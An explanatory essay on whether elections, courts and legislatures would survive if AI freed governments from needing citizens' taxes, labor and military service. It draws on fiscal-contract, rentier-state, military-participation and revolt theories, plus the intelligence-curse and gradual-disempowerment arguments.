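# Would democratic checks survive if AI ended the state's dependence on its citizens' labor?

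## The question, and how much states rely on their citizens today

Modern governments depend on their own citizens for tax revenue, soldiers, police and officials. One family of theories in political science and economics holds that rulers accept elections, legislatures and courts because of this dependence, since people who supply what the state needs can ask for something in return. Artificial intelligence (AI) might allow machines to generate the revenue and do the work of soldiers and police instead. Scholars and AI researchers disagree about whether democratic institutions would survive if states no longer needed their citizens in these ways.

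The disagreement also matters for relations between countries. Suppose a democracy leads the world in AI and wants other countries not to race it, or to keep selling it chipmaking equipment. In return, it promises them a share of the gains once its lead is secure. While it still needs their cooperation, they can punish a breach by cutting off the equipment or restarting their own AI programs. By the time the promise falls due, the leader will be dominant and they will no longer be able to do either. Its best answer is probably that it is a democracy, so its voters, legislature and courts will hold it to its word. But the same AI may also end the government's dependence on its citizens, which could weaken those checks.

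The other states want a credible commitment, which is a promise they can believe because the promiser would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, or because something prevents the promiser from breaking it. A bank, for example, believes a mortgage borrower's promise to repay because it can take the house. For the AI promise, let G be what the leading government would gain by keeping everything for itself, F the penalty that foreign states could impose for that, and D the penalty that its own citizens and institutions could impose. The promise is credible if F + D is greater than G. Dominance in AI drives F toward zero and very likely raises G, because there is more to keep, so the promise depends on D. D is the chance that domestic checks still work when the promise falls due, multiplied by the penalty those checks would impose for cheating foreigners, so it is close to zero if either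 of them is.

### The terms, and three separate questions

Democratic checks are the ways citizens and institutions can stop, punish or remove a government: elections, protest, legislatures, courts and a free press. Citizens exercise vertical checks over their rulers, as when voters turn a governing party out of office. Branches of the state exercise horizontal checks over each other. In 2026, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled against a large portion of President Donald Trump's tariffs, and the Treasury refunded $145 billion over the year as a result, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). A theory of democratic checks has to explain why the government paid even though the court commands no troops and collects no taxes.

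One possible explanation is citizen leverage, meaning whatever citizens can withhold that the state needs: taxes, labor, military service or obedience. Rail workers who can stop the country's freight have leverage. A retired passenger has very little, though the passenger's vote counts as much as a train driver's. Leverage is therefore different from democratic checks such as the vote, and the dispute is over how much those checks depend on leverage.

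Two more terms come from the study of oil-producing countries, the closest historical examples of governments that can fund themselves without their people's work. Rent is income from controlling a scarce asset, beyond what is needed to keep the asset in production. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce, including a normal return on the investment, and sells for $70, the remaining $60 is rent. A rentier state gets its income mainly from rents rather than from taxes on its population. Kuwait is a standard example, since oil provides most of the government's income and residents pay no personal income tax.

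Discussions of AI and democracy often run together three questions that need different evidence. The first is the historical question of why rulers accepted checks at all, and the answer may well involve taxes and armies. The second is whether those checks will survive. This is a separate question because a ruler who would never have granted a parliament may still find it too dangerous to close one that has sat for two centuries. What the ruler would lose or risk by closing it is called the removal cost. If removal costs are high, a theory could be right about why checks arose and still wrongly predict what happens once the original cause has gone.

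The remaining question is external binding, or whether surviving checks would hold a government to promises made to people who cannot vote in its elections. Even a healthy democracy with strong courts, which would seem like a trustworthy partner in general, might break a promise to share its AI gains because its checks work. Its voters may prefer to keep the money, and a government that answers to them may oblige. The promise with which this section began depends on favorable answers about survival and external binding. It does not strictly depend on one about emergence, although most of the arguments about survival start there.

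### What a state takes from its citizens

A state's reliance on its citizens is easiest to measure in money. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025), the US federal government collected $5,235 billion in fiscal year 2025. Individual income taxes brought in $2,656 billion, and payroll taxes, which are taxes on wages that fund social insurance, brought in $1,748 billion. Together they made up 84% of receipts. Corporations paid $452 billion in income tax, or about 9%.

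The average rich country has a different mix, with much heavier taxes on spending. Across the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, social security contributions supplied an average of 25.5% of tax revenue in 2023, personal income tax 23.7%, value added tax 20.5% and other consumption taxes 10.8% (OECD, *Revenue Statistics 2025*, 2025). Together, these taxes on what people earn and buy supplied about 80% of tax revenue.

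| Share of revenue | US federal government, fiscal 2025 (CBO) | OECD average, 2023 (OECD) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 50.7% | 23.7% |
| Payroll taxes or social security contributions | 33.4% | 25.5% |
| Consumption taxes and customs duties | 3.7% (customs only) | 31.3% (consumption taxes) |
| Corporate income tax | 8.6% | 11.9% |
| Property and other | 3.5% | 7.6% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the OECD figures cover all levels of government, while the federal accounts leave out the sales and property taxes that American states and cities levy. The 84% figure is a fair measure of how much the federal government relies on taxing individuals and their pay, but it overstates how much the government relies on their work. Wages are the largest part of the US income tax base, as CBO notes, but the same tax also falls on dividends, interest and capital gains. An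 investor who lives off a portfolio of AI companies pays income tax without working.

Taxes do not cover all US government spending, either. In fiscal 2026 the government took in a record $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion, BNN Bloomberg reported, so it borrowed about 27 cents of every dollar it spent. Borrowing reduces its dependence on taxpayers only temporarily, because lenders presumably expect to be repaid from later taxes.

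Taxpayers also have less leverage than these sums suggest. Employers deduct much of the income tax from paychecks before workers receive them, so an individual who wants to refuse payment has little left to withhold. Taxpayers' leverage is collective and mostly indirect, because a government that depends on taxing wages has a reason to want its people employed, educated and reasonably willing to comply.

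Besides tax revenue, a state needs soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. It needs officials to assess taxes, run the courts and carry out orders, and they can delay, leak or resign. It also needs workers to keep cities supplied, and a strike can stop those supplies within days. Far fewer people serve in the army or the civil service than pay tax, but if a small number of them refuse to cooperate at the right moment, they can bring down even a solvent government. A state could stop depending on its citizens for one of these things long before the others.

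### Labor's share of income

The labor share, the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits, is a broader measure of how much an economy depends on them. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income, which is all earnings from production, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), which draws on Commerce Department data. The official annual series, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, gives 53.0% for 2021, 51.4% for 2024 and 50.9% for 2025.

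International Business Times reports that 2026 is on course to fall below half, which would be the first time since 1929. The article describes it as the first since records began, but the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis puts 1929, the first year on record, at 49.5% in a slightly older edition of the table.

The decline in the same table can't be attributed mainly to AI, because about six of the nearly nine points were lost before AI systems could do much paid work. The share fell from a peak of 58.4% in 1970 to 52.2% by 2014, partly recovered to 54.6% in the pandemic year of 2020, and has fallen since. A falling share also need not mean falling pay, since profits have grown faster than pay. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) records a rise of $206 billion in corporate profits from current production in that quarter,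 after $384 billion in the quarter before.

Other measures put labor's share at different levels but also show it falling. In *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, Phillips (2026) reported for the news site Axios that labor's share in nonfarm businesses fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a further drop the following quarter.

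So far, there has been no matching shift in who pays for the government. Individual income and payroll taxes made up 85% of federal receipts in fiscal 2023 and 84% in both 2024 and 2025, on CBO's figures. In the first eight months of fiscal 2026, collections of both taxes rose again while corporate income tax receipts fell, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026). Other rich countries have come to rely more on taxing workers. The OECD (2025) found that social security contributions grew as a share of the economy in 26 of 36 member countries in 2024, and that personal income tax revenue rose in 28 of them as governments raised effective tax rates on labor. The state's dependence on taxing labor is what matters to a theory about why rulers put up with taxpayers, and it can evidently move in the opposite direction from labor's share of income, at least for some years.

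### How near the premise is

The Remote Labor Index is probably the best single gauge of whether AI can do people's paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave real paid freelance projects to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, set to high effort, reached 41.3%. The next-best score in the company's comparison table was 21.3%.

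That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months. The index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver over the internet, which leaves out nursing, construction, policing and war, and a job involves much more than a single project. Even on these projects, the best system still falls short of the professional in more than half of cases. But such a fast rise makes it hard to dismiss the premise as remote, at least for office work.

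A government fully independent of its citizens' labor could fund itself, defend itself, administer the country and keep goods moving without needing their help. No government is close to this. For instance, to replace individual income and payroll taxes with corporate income tax alone, the United States would have had to collect nearly eleven times as much from corporations in 2025 as it did. People assume full independence for the sake of argument because it isolates the question of whether anything besides citizens' leverage keeps democratic checks in place.

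States would become partly independent of their citizens' labor before they became fully independent, and most of the political danger or opportunity may lie in that period. Some groups would lose their leverage years before others. A government might be able to replace striking programmers but not striking dockworkers, or its clerks but not its infantry. A ruler who wanted to remove democratic checks could act once the state could do without the people who would resist, even if it still needed others. But citizens would still have some leverage during this period, and could use it to entrench protections they might not be able to win later.

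There are three main views of what would happen to democratic checks. The most pessimistic is that they depend on the state's need for its people, so governments will strip them of real power or abolish them as AI removes that need. Others hold that established institutions would last because they now have defenders, habits and legal powers of their own, and removing them would do a ruler more harm than good. The third view is that the outcome depends mainly on who controls the AI systems, especially those that can use force or carry out orders, and that the source of the government's revenue is secondary.

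## Why rulers accepted checks: taxes, armies and the threat of revolt

Most of the reasoning behind the pessimistic view comes from theories that social scientists developed long before modern AI to explain why rulers who could have governed alone agreed to share power. Some of these theories focus on rulers' need for money, some on their need for soldiers, and others on their fear of revolution. They don't all imply the same thing about AI, because a government that doesn't need its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers may still fear a revolt.

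### The fiscal contract

In a fiscal contract, rulers grant representation and taxpayers cooperate with taxation in return. A ruler might want this exchange because taxes are hard to collect. Merchants can hide goods, understate profits or leave the country, and chasing them costs money. Bates and Lien (1985) argued in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* that a government seeking revenue may therefore do better to give taxpayers some of the policies they want, so that they pay more willingly.

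In Bates and Lien's model, people with more mobile assets can get better terms from the government. A cloth merchant who dislikes the king's terms can ship the next cargo through another port, but a farmer can't move a field. In the working-paper version, they present this as an account of how particular parts of the private sector gain control over policy when a government needs revenue. It does not by itself explain universal suffrage. A company deciding where to build its next data center is more mobile than a factory worker with a family and a rented house. On this reasoning, an AI economy might leave the owners of movable capital with a good deal of influence over the government and most voters with little.

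Willingness to pay also depends on what taxpayers think of their rulers and of each other. The political scientist Margaret Levi assumed in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that rulers take as much revenue as they can, within the limits set by their bargaining power and the costs of assessing, collecting and enforcing a tax. This assumption can apply to elected politicians as well as kings. *A predatory democracy?*, an essay on taxation in classical Athens, traces the city's drive for revenue to an implicit bargain between its politicians and its poor majority.

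No ruler can afford to audit everyone, so much of the revenue comes from what Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance. People choose to pay, but they know the state may punish them if they don't. They are more likely to pay if they expect the ruler to keep the bargain and their neighbors to pay too. A parliament can help with both, since its members can see where the money goes and commit their communities to paying. Levi, Tyler and Sacks, in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, extend the idea to military enlistment, where a government seen as legitimate can also expect more cooperation than it could get by force.

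European rulers needed so much money because of war. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the sociologist Tilly (1985) recounts that until the sixteenth century, the English expected their kings to live off the income from royal property and to levy taxes only for war. But war became steadily more expensive. British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, and in general taxes rarely fell back to their old level after a war.

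In Tilly's account, rulers fighting rivals needed men, food and money. They took these from the population, and built tax offices, police forces and courts to do so. Where people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, which limited what they could do afterwards. Rulers became "vulnerable to courts, to assemblies, to withdrawals of credit, services, and expertise".

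Tilly contrasts this with many former colonies, which got their weapons and military training from abroad, often from the United States or the Soviet Union. Their rulers had less need to bargain with the population for the means of force, and the army could easily overshadow every other institution. These states may be a closer parallel to the AI case than oil producers are, because outside suppliers gave them weapons and training, not only the money to pay for them. But Tilly offered the essay as a tentative argument, with "no evidence worthy of the name", so it is better treated as a hypothesis.

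Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that representation in medieval England, the most famous case for the bargaining account, began as an obligation imposed by the Crown and not as the result of a bargain. In this account, England had the most centralized state in Europe before it had a parliament, and the Crown was strong enough to order nobles to attend and to make towns and counties send representatives with authority to make binding decisions for them. Communities had to pay their representatives' expenses, which for a knight could be double the daily wage for military service. Demands for rights came later, in response to taxes that the Crown was already collecting effectively. In France, where local groups were strong enough to bargain hard, representation never became the way the whole country was governed.

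If Boucoyannis is right, Parliament became powerful because the Crown taxed the nobility, which gave the people most able to resist the king a reason to organize and control him. In this account, a weak ruler's need for money did not create representation, though Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining may have mattered later, when governments extended rights to more people. In an AI economy, it would then matter more whether the government actually taxed the most powerful people than whether it needed their money. If the owners of AI companies paid little tax, they would have less reason to want a strong legislature.

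### What representation is worth to a ruler

An example with made-up numbers shows when the fiscal contract benefits a ruler. Suppose citizens earn 100 in total and the ruler taxes them at 30%. Without representation they pay 60% of what they owe, so the ruler collects 18. With representation they pay 90%, so the ruler collects 27, which is 9 more. If sharing power costs the ruler the equivalent of 5, for instance in unwelcome policies, the ruler grants representation and is 4 better off.

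Now suppose machines take over much of the citizens' work, and the citizens' taxable income falls to 20. Representation would raise revenue from 3.6 to 5.4, a gain of only 1.8, so the ruler refuses it. With these numbers, the ruler refuses representation once citizens' income drops below about 56.

Suppose instead that citizens still earn 100, but the ruler also receives 100 from an oil field. Representation now raises total revenue from 118 to 127, and this gain of 9 still exceeds the cost of 5. If an extra unit of revenue is worth as much to a rich ruler as to a poor one, the oil does not change the ruler's choice.

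Oil weakens the bargain only if extra money matters less to a ruler who already has plenty. A common way to represent this is to value revenue by its natural logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same amount. With no outside income, representation is then worth ln(27/18) = 0.41 to the ruler. With 100 from oil, it is worth ln(127/118) = 0.07. If the ruler counts sharing power as a loss of 0.2 on this scale, the bargain ends once outside income reaches about 23.

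| Citizens' taxable income | Outside income | Extra revenue from representation | Value of that revenue to the ruler (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 9 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 100 | 9 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 100 | 1.8 | 0.02 |

On the logarithmic scale, a fall in citizens' income makes no difference by itself, because a ruler with no other income badly needs even the little they can pay. Their contribution becomes unimportant only when the ruler has another source of money. Oil provides one but leaves citizens' earnings in place. AI that replaces labor may provide one and also reduce what citizens can pay, as in the bottom row. But if citizens owned a large part of the AI industry, their taxable income might not fall at all.

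The result also depends on the gap between 60% compliance without representation and 90% with it. Suppose deductions from pay and automated audits raised compliance without representation to 85%. Representation would then add only 1.5 in revenue, and the ruler would refuse it even though citizens still earned 100. Better tax enforcement could therefore end the bargain without any change in who does the work.

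These calculations all concern a ruler deciding whether to grant representation, and they leave out how hard it would be to abolish a parliament that already exists.

### Rentier states

The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the idea of the rentier state its modern form in a 1970 essay on Iran, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed it in *The Rentier State* (1987), a book on the Arab world. They asked how living on rents changes a country's politics.

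Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, divide explanations of the resource curse into demand-side and supply-side ones. On the demand side, a government with oil money doesn't need to persuade people to pay taxes, so citizens have no occasion to ask for a say and the government has no reason to accept limits on its power in exchange. Low taxes and generous public spending also leave people with fewer grievances. And because the government doesn't need to collect small sums from millions of people, it may never build a disciplined bureaucracy, and without one there is less control over how it spends its money.

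Supply-side explanations are about what a ruler does with the money. Citizens may want democracy as much as anyone, but the ruler can buy off potential opponents with jobs, contracts and subsidies, or pay police and soldiers to suppress them. This does not depend on the fiscal contract, since even a government that taxed its people heavily could repress them more if it also had oil revenue.

The two explanations imply different dangers from AI. If the demand-side account is right, a government could preserve some of the pressure for representation by continuing to tax ordinary people, even if it did not need the money. But taxing them would do little to prevent repression. On the supply-side account, protection has to come from control over how the government spends its income and whom its forces obey.

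Both accounts are mainly about countries that have not yet become democratic. Wiens and colleagues point out that if oil works by stopping democratic institutions from emerging, it can't do that in a country that already has them. Legislators and voters in such a country can also watch how the government spends the new oil money. The theory that pessimists about AI most often use as a precedent therefore gives established democracies some grounds for hope, at least if their institutions are firmly in place before the AI income arrives.

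### Armies

For much of history, a ruler who wanted a large army needed ordinary people to fight in it, as well as money. Stokes-Avery recounts in *Sacrifice, Citizenship, and Democratic Power* that Aristotle observed Greek states giving more people political rights as the states grew and their infantry became stronger. An army built on infantry needed large numbers of men, not just the few who could afford horses.

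The sociologist Stanislav Andreski turned this into a general theory in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). Its central measure is the military participation ratio, the share of the population that serves in the armed forces. Andreski expected societies with higher ratios to be more equal, because he thought power ultimately rests on the ability to use violence. Where a few knights do the fighting, they can take most of the wealth and keep the rest of the population out of politics. When a ruler has to arm the peasants, treating them badly becomes harder and more dangerous.

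In *Forged Through Fire* (2016), the political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth describe a bargain in which rulers gave ordinary people political rights when winning wars required large numbers of them. Rulers had less reason to do so when cavalry or mercenaries were enough. This resembles the fiscal contract, with military service in place of taxes. But soldiers, unlike taxpayers, have weapons and the training to use them, so a ruler has to worry about what they will do as well as whether they turn up.

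A large army isn't sufficient for democracy. North Korea has one of the largest in the world relative to its population and holds no free elections. Andreski's theory allows for such cases, since he thought that growing armed forces also tend to make a society more hierarchical, with everyone subordinate to a single authority. Mass service gives people leverage only if they can act together against their commanders, and harsh enough discipline can prevent that.

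Andreski also considered what would happen if organized forces became too strong for an unarmed population to resist. In a passage from his 1954 book, quoted in the history blog essay *Stanislav Andreski* (Liberty and Power, 2005), he imagined a country with deep democratic traditions, such as the United States, gaining control of the world. He thought improved transport and communications, and the growing advantage of armies over civilians, would make the world's population fairly easy to hold down. He asked whether such a country would keep to its traditions, and answered, "It does not seem so." His answer is speculation, but the question is close to whether a democracy that leads in AI can be trusted.

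### The threat of revolt

People who pay no taxes and serve in no army can still riot. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that fear of revolution was the main reason elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer people the vote. Their theory has to explain why the elites didn't simply give the poor some money and keep political power.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor would not have trusted the elite to keep paying them. Revolution is possible only at certain moments, for example when an economic slump brings crowds onto the streets. The elite will promise generous payments at such a moment, but has no reason to continue them once the crowds have gone home. The poor know this, so they may prefer to revolt while they can. Giving them the vote solves the problem because they can then set taxes themselves, even when revolt is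 not a threat.

In their model, let y be a poor person's yearly income and T the most that taxes on the rich could add to it. Let R be the yearly income that person could expect after a revolution, which is lower the more of the economy the revolution would destroy. The chance that revolution is possible in any given year is q, and β is the weight people put on next year's income relative to this year's. With the vote, a poor person gets y + T every year. With only a promise, the transfer T arrives in the years when the elite is afraid. Judged at a moment of unrest, the promise is worth the same as a steady yearly income of

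y + T × [1 − β(1 − q)].

If that is at least R, transfers are enough to prevent a revolution. If it is less, the elite has to extend the vote.

As another made-up example, let y be 10, T be 5, R be 12 and β be 0.9. The poor then get 10 from doing nothing, 12 from revolution and 15 from the vote. If unrest is possible in one year out of ten, the elite's promise is worth only 10.95, so the poor would revolt unless they got the vote. If unrest is possible every other year, the promise is worth 12.75 and they accept it. The promise is worth the same as revolution when unrest is possible one year in three. The algebra here follows the original paper, not the correction that Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later posted under the same title.

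A more frequent threat of revolt makes the elite less likely to extend the vote, because people who can often threaten it can enforce its promises themselves and don't need a lasting guarantee. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state well before it got a real democracy, while Britain and France, whose labor movements were much weaker, extended the vote.

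Like the foreign governments that have to decide whether to trust an AI leader's promise to share its gains, the poor in this model have power now but expect to lose it. If citizens expected AI to end their ability to threaten the government, a promise of generous payments to everyone would be worth little, and they would do better to demand lasting protections early. Once automated police could defeat any uprising, R would fall below y in the model, and the elite would have no reason to offer the poor money or votes.

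British history fits the theory fairly well. Riots and unrest preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote further, but the House of Commons saw no danger and was largely hostile. After a sharp economic downturn and the Hyde Park riots of 1866, Parliament expanded the electorate in 1867 from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. The contrast between the 1850s and 1867 is better evidence than Grey's speech, because Grey was trying to persuade a parliament of property owners and would probably have warned them of revolution whatever his motives.

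The 1832 act is harder to explain this way. It brought the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. In the basic model, a reform that leaves the poor in the minority is worthless as a commitment, because they still can't set taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual reforms. They also accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably contributed to democratization, especially to votes for women.

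The part of Acemoglu and Robinson's model that matters most for whether democracy would survive AI is its assumption that the elite can never take back the vote once it has extended it. They know that coups happen, but argue that excluding people from politics becomes relatively hard once they have the vote and have formed parties. Without this assumption, extending the vote would be no more credible than promising money. The assumption does not hold in one of their own cases. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, legislators took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup in 1851. French voters had had very little time to organize parties that could defend their rights. Voters in today's older democracies have had several generations, but they have also been able to back their parties with their work, taxes and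 military service.

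## The case that AI would hollow out democratic checks

The core of the pessimistic view is that if rulers shared power because they needed people's taxes, work and military service, they would have much less reason to share it once machines supplied these things. This would not require a coup, because elections and courts could continue while gradually losing their influence over what governments do.

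### What the wealthy have to fear from voters

Nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and democracy became common only in the last two hundred. The democracies of ancient Greece died out after a few centuries. Democracy's recent rise began at about the same time as the Industrial Revolution, so it may depend on economic conditions that arrived with industry and could disappear with full automation.

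In a farming society, the rich own land, which the poor can seize and divide without destroying it. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of theories about why democracies arise and last, draws on the political scientist Carles Boix's argument that mobile capital limits how heavily voters can tax the rich, so the rich have less to fear from democracy. Industrial owners also had reasons to make concessions, because they needed workers who could read, a strike in one factory could stop production in several others, and governments were arming large numbers of ordinary men.

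Full automation would remove most of these reasons. People without jobs can't strike, and refusing the draft has no effect on an army that doesn't need recruits. Tax-funded schools would no longer raise profits. Most people might live on welfare while a small group lived on investments, so voters would probably demand more redistribution than they do now. The rich would have more to fear from elections just as voters lost other ways to pressure them.

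Invented figures can illustrate how these changes combine. Suppose democracy costs a country's owners 10 a year in taxes, but 4 comes back to them through a more productive workforce, for a net cost of 6. Ruling without it would cost them 12 in strikes, riots and policing, so they are better off with democracy. After automation, voters raise the taxes to 20, none of it comes back, and automated policing cuts the cost of repression to 3. Democracy now costs the owners 17 a year more than repression. With these figures, they would prefer repression even if any one of the three changes had not happened. But this comparison leaves out the cost of removing democracy. If that came to more than 17 a year, the owners would keep democracy.

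Pessimists disagree about how easily governments could tax AI wealth. Von Knebel expects it to resemble oil, which owners can't move abroad to avoid taxes, so they have a strong reason to resist democracy. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks AI companies could hold their intellectual property in tax havens and charge their subsidiaries elsewhere for using it. This seems more likely for software, though data centers are harder to move. Owners who could avoid taxes this way would have less to fear from voters, but winning elections would also do less for voters.

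### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of online essays by Drago and Laine, focuses on the neglect of people rather than the abolition of democracy. It argues that states and companies invest in ordinary people because they bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can affect whether the powerful stay in power, by voting or threatening revolt. For example, a government that taxes wages gets some of its money back when it builds a school. Software companies offered staff free meals and laundry because good programmers were hard to replace.

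If AI did the same work more cheaply, powerful actors would get no financial return from investing in people and would lose their incentive to do so. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse. They reject the objection that some jobs will survive because people want a human to do them. Most parents probably want human teachers, but Drago and Laine argue that the government would gain no revenue from funding the school, and parents without wages couldn't pay the fees.

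People who make this case expect AI to weaken democratic checks more than the resource curse does. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and its army, and it has some reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could replace the officials and soldiers too, and it wouldn't run out.

However, oil states with similar incomes have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states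 to prevent it.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect anyone from the intelligence curse. Rulers who give way to a threat can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and armed drones could eliminate the threat. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the franchise also assumes that rulers can later break promises they make under pressure. Good public services are also not the same as democratic checks. Oman's people got clinics but no power to remove the sultan.

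The argument is less convincing about voting. Drones can stop an uprising, but they don't change the result of an honest election, and a politician who neglects millions of unemployed voters can still lose office. Drago and Laine concede that countries that were already relatively strong democracies when they found oil, such as Norway, escaped the political harm of oil wealth. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary for avoiding the intelligence curse, though they think few countries have institutions as good as Norway's. The curse gives governments one less reason to look after people, but that alone doesn't show that elections would stop working.

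If rich countries came to depend on taxing AI companies as heavily as some states depend on natural resources, Drago and Laine would take it as evidence that the curse had begun. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Rich countries don't yet depend on AI companies this heavily, since corporate taxes supply only about a tenth of revenue in the United States and supplied 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022.

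This measure is useful for judging how exposed a government is, but it doesn't reliably show whether its democracy is failing. Norway would trigger the warning despite being one of the most democratic countries in the world. The measure could also miss a real change, because any tax a few rich investors paid on their AI shares would count as personal income tax.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

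In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues try to explain how voting itself could lose its force. They distinguish explicit control over the state, such as elections, from the implicit influence people have because the state needs them to function. They suspect that implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because every society has had it. In their account, the state depends on citizens in three main ways, and AI could replace them in each. The most familiar is tax revenue, more of which would come from AI companies' profits as machines replaced workers.

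People also staff the army, the police and the intelligence services, and this restrains a government in two ways. It can't do too much harm to the communities its forces come from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse an order. Automated forces would not come from any community, and if they worked as intended, they would not refuse orders. Surveillance might also let the government stop a protest before it began.

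The legal system also depends on people's judgment. Officials and judges decide how a rule applies to a particular case, and sometimes they soften it. If AI systems drafted the laws, interpreted them and decided cases, people would have less discretion. The law might also become so complicated that citizens would need an AI system to explain it before they could challenge the government. This argument goes further than the older theories about taxes and armies, because it concerns people who carry out the state's decisions as well as those who supply its resources.

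Governments would have ordinary reasons for all of these changes. AI administration could be cheaper and more consistent, and AI officials would not take bribes or build their own power bases. Countries that kept people in these roles might fall behind rivals that didn't. Each decision could look sensible, and citizens could lose power without anyone intending it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence over the economy, culture and the state would also reinforce each other. For example, a company that replaced its workers could spend some of the savings on lobbying against limits on automation and on ads promoting it. More companies would then automate, and their former employees would have less money for unions, campaigns or newspapers. The government could tax the companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for money just as it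 stopped needing their labor. The government could also regulate AI-generated propaganda, but that would give it more power over what people read.

How far this would go depends on the strength of the connections. Suppose people lose 10 units of economic influence, each unit lost reduces their political influence by half a unit, and each unit of political influence lost reduces their economic influence by another half-unit. The total economic loss is 10/(1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or about 13, so the feedback adds little. If both connections were 0.9, the loss would be about 53. If both were 1, the loss would keep growing until people had no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think the connections exist, but a runaway loss requires them to be strong. They also accept that influence between these systems can run in either direction, so a working legislature could still break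 up companies or protect unions.

They describe a political outcome in which people still vote, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Politicians already vote on long bills that specialists wrote for them and that they haven't read, so this is less of a break with the present than it sounds. Voters could still dismiss the politicians, who could still replace the AI. The danger is greater if no one outside the AI system can tell whether it is doing what the legislature asked.

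A gradual decline would cause particular trouble for foreign governments relying on a democracy's courts and legislature to enforce its promise to share AI gains, because there might be no clear moment when those institutions stopped working.

### When the rich no longer need the rest

Carvalho argues that the relationship between social classes matters most, and that the state's position depends on it. Throughout history, the wealthy have depended on people with skills and people who could work. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow food, a steward to run the estate and a blacksmith. European elites later accepted democracy and welfare states partly because strikes and riots disrupted production. If AI and robots ended this dependence, elites would gain from undoing public education, public health care, pensions and unemployment insurance, because they would pay less tax and lose nothing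 they needed. They would also have no material reason to support a universal basic income.

Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. The family sells cars, pays its workers, and buys food, clothes and household help with the profits, and the government can tax nearly every step. If the family instead uses the factory to make robots that grow its food, make its clothes and clean its house, there are no sales, wages or profits to tax. The example is extreme, since even a very rich family would probably still want chips, medicines and minerals that it couldn't make on its own land.

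Rentier states have plenty of money of their own, but Carvalho expects AI to make governments poorer, because income tax revenue would collapse just as more people needed welfare. Governments would have to make a deal with AI companies for revenue, which would give the companies power over how it was spent. A government would then depend on those companies instead of on its citizens' labor. Even if it wanted to keep a promise to share AI gains with other countries, it might be unable to get the money from the companies.

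Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues as evidence that technology can reduce the threat of unrest. They found that local governments in China responded to protests by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduced unrest. This is one of the few parts of the pessimistic case with direct evidence from AI. But China had no competitive elections to begin with, so the research shows that the tools can work, but not that an elected government would use them in the same way. Carvalho presents the whole scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome, and accepts that AI might instead bring abundance and greater freedom.

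Elites may also disagree with each other. Unlike the owners of a weapons company, the owners of a supermarket chain or a carmaker need customers with money, so they have a reason to support public payments. This would protect people only while selling to them remained a large part of the economy.

Replacing wages could quickly concentrate economic power because ownership of capital is very unequal, whereas without slavery each person owns exactly one worker. The labor economist David Autor drew this contrast when discussing income in *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, a January 2026 interview with Frueh. He called the labor market the most important social institution, partly because it spreads income widely. The contrast also applies to leverage, since everyone who works has something to withhold, while a few shareholders may control most of an automated economy.

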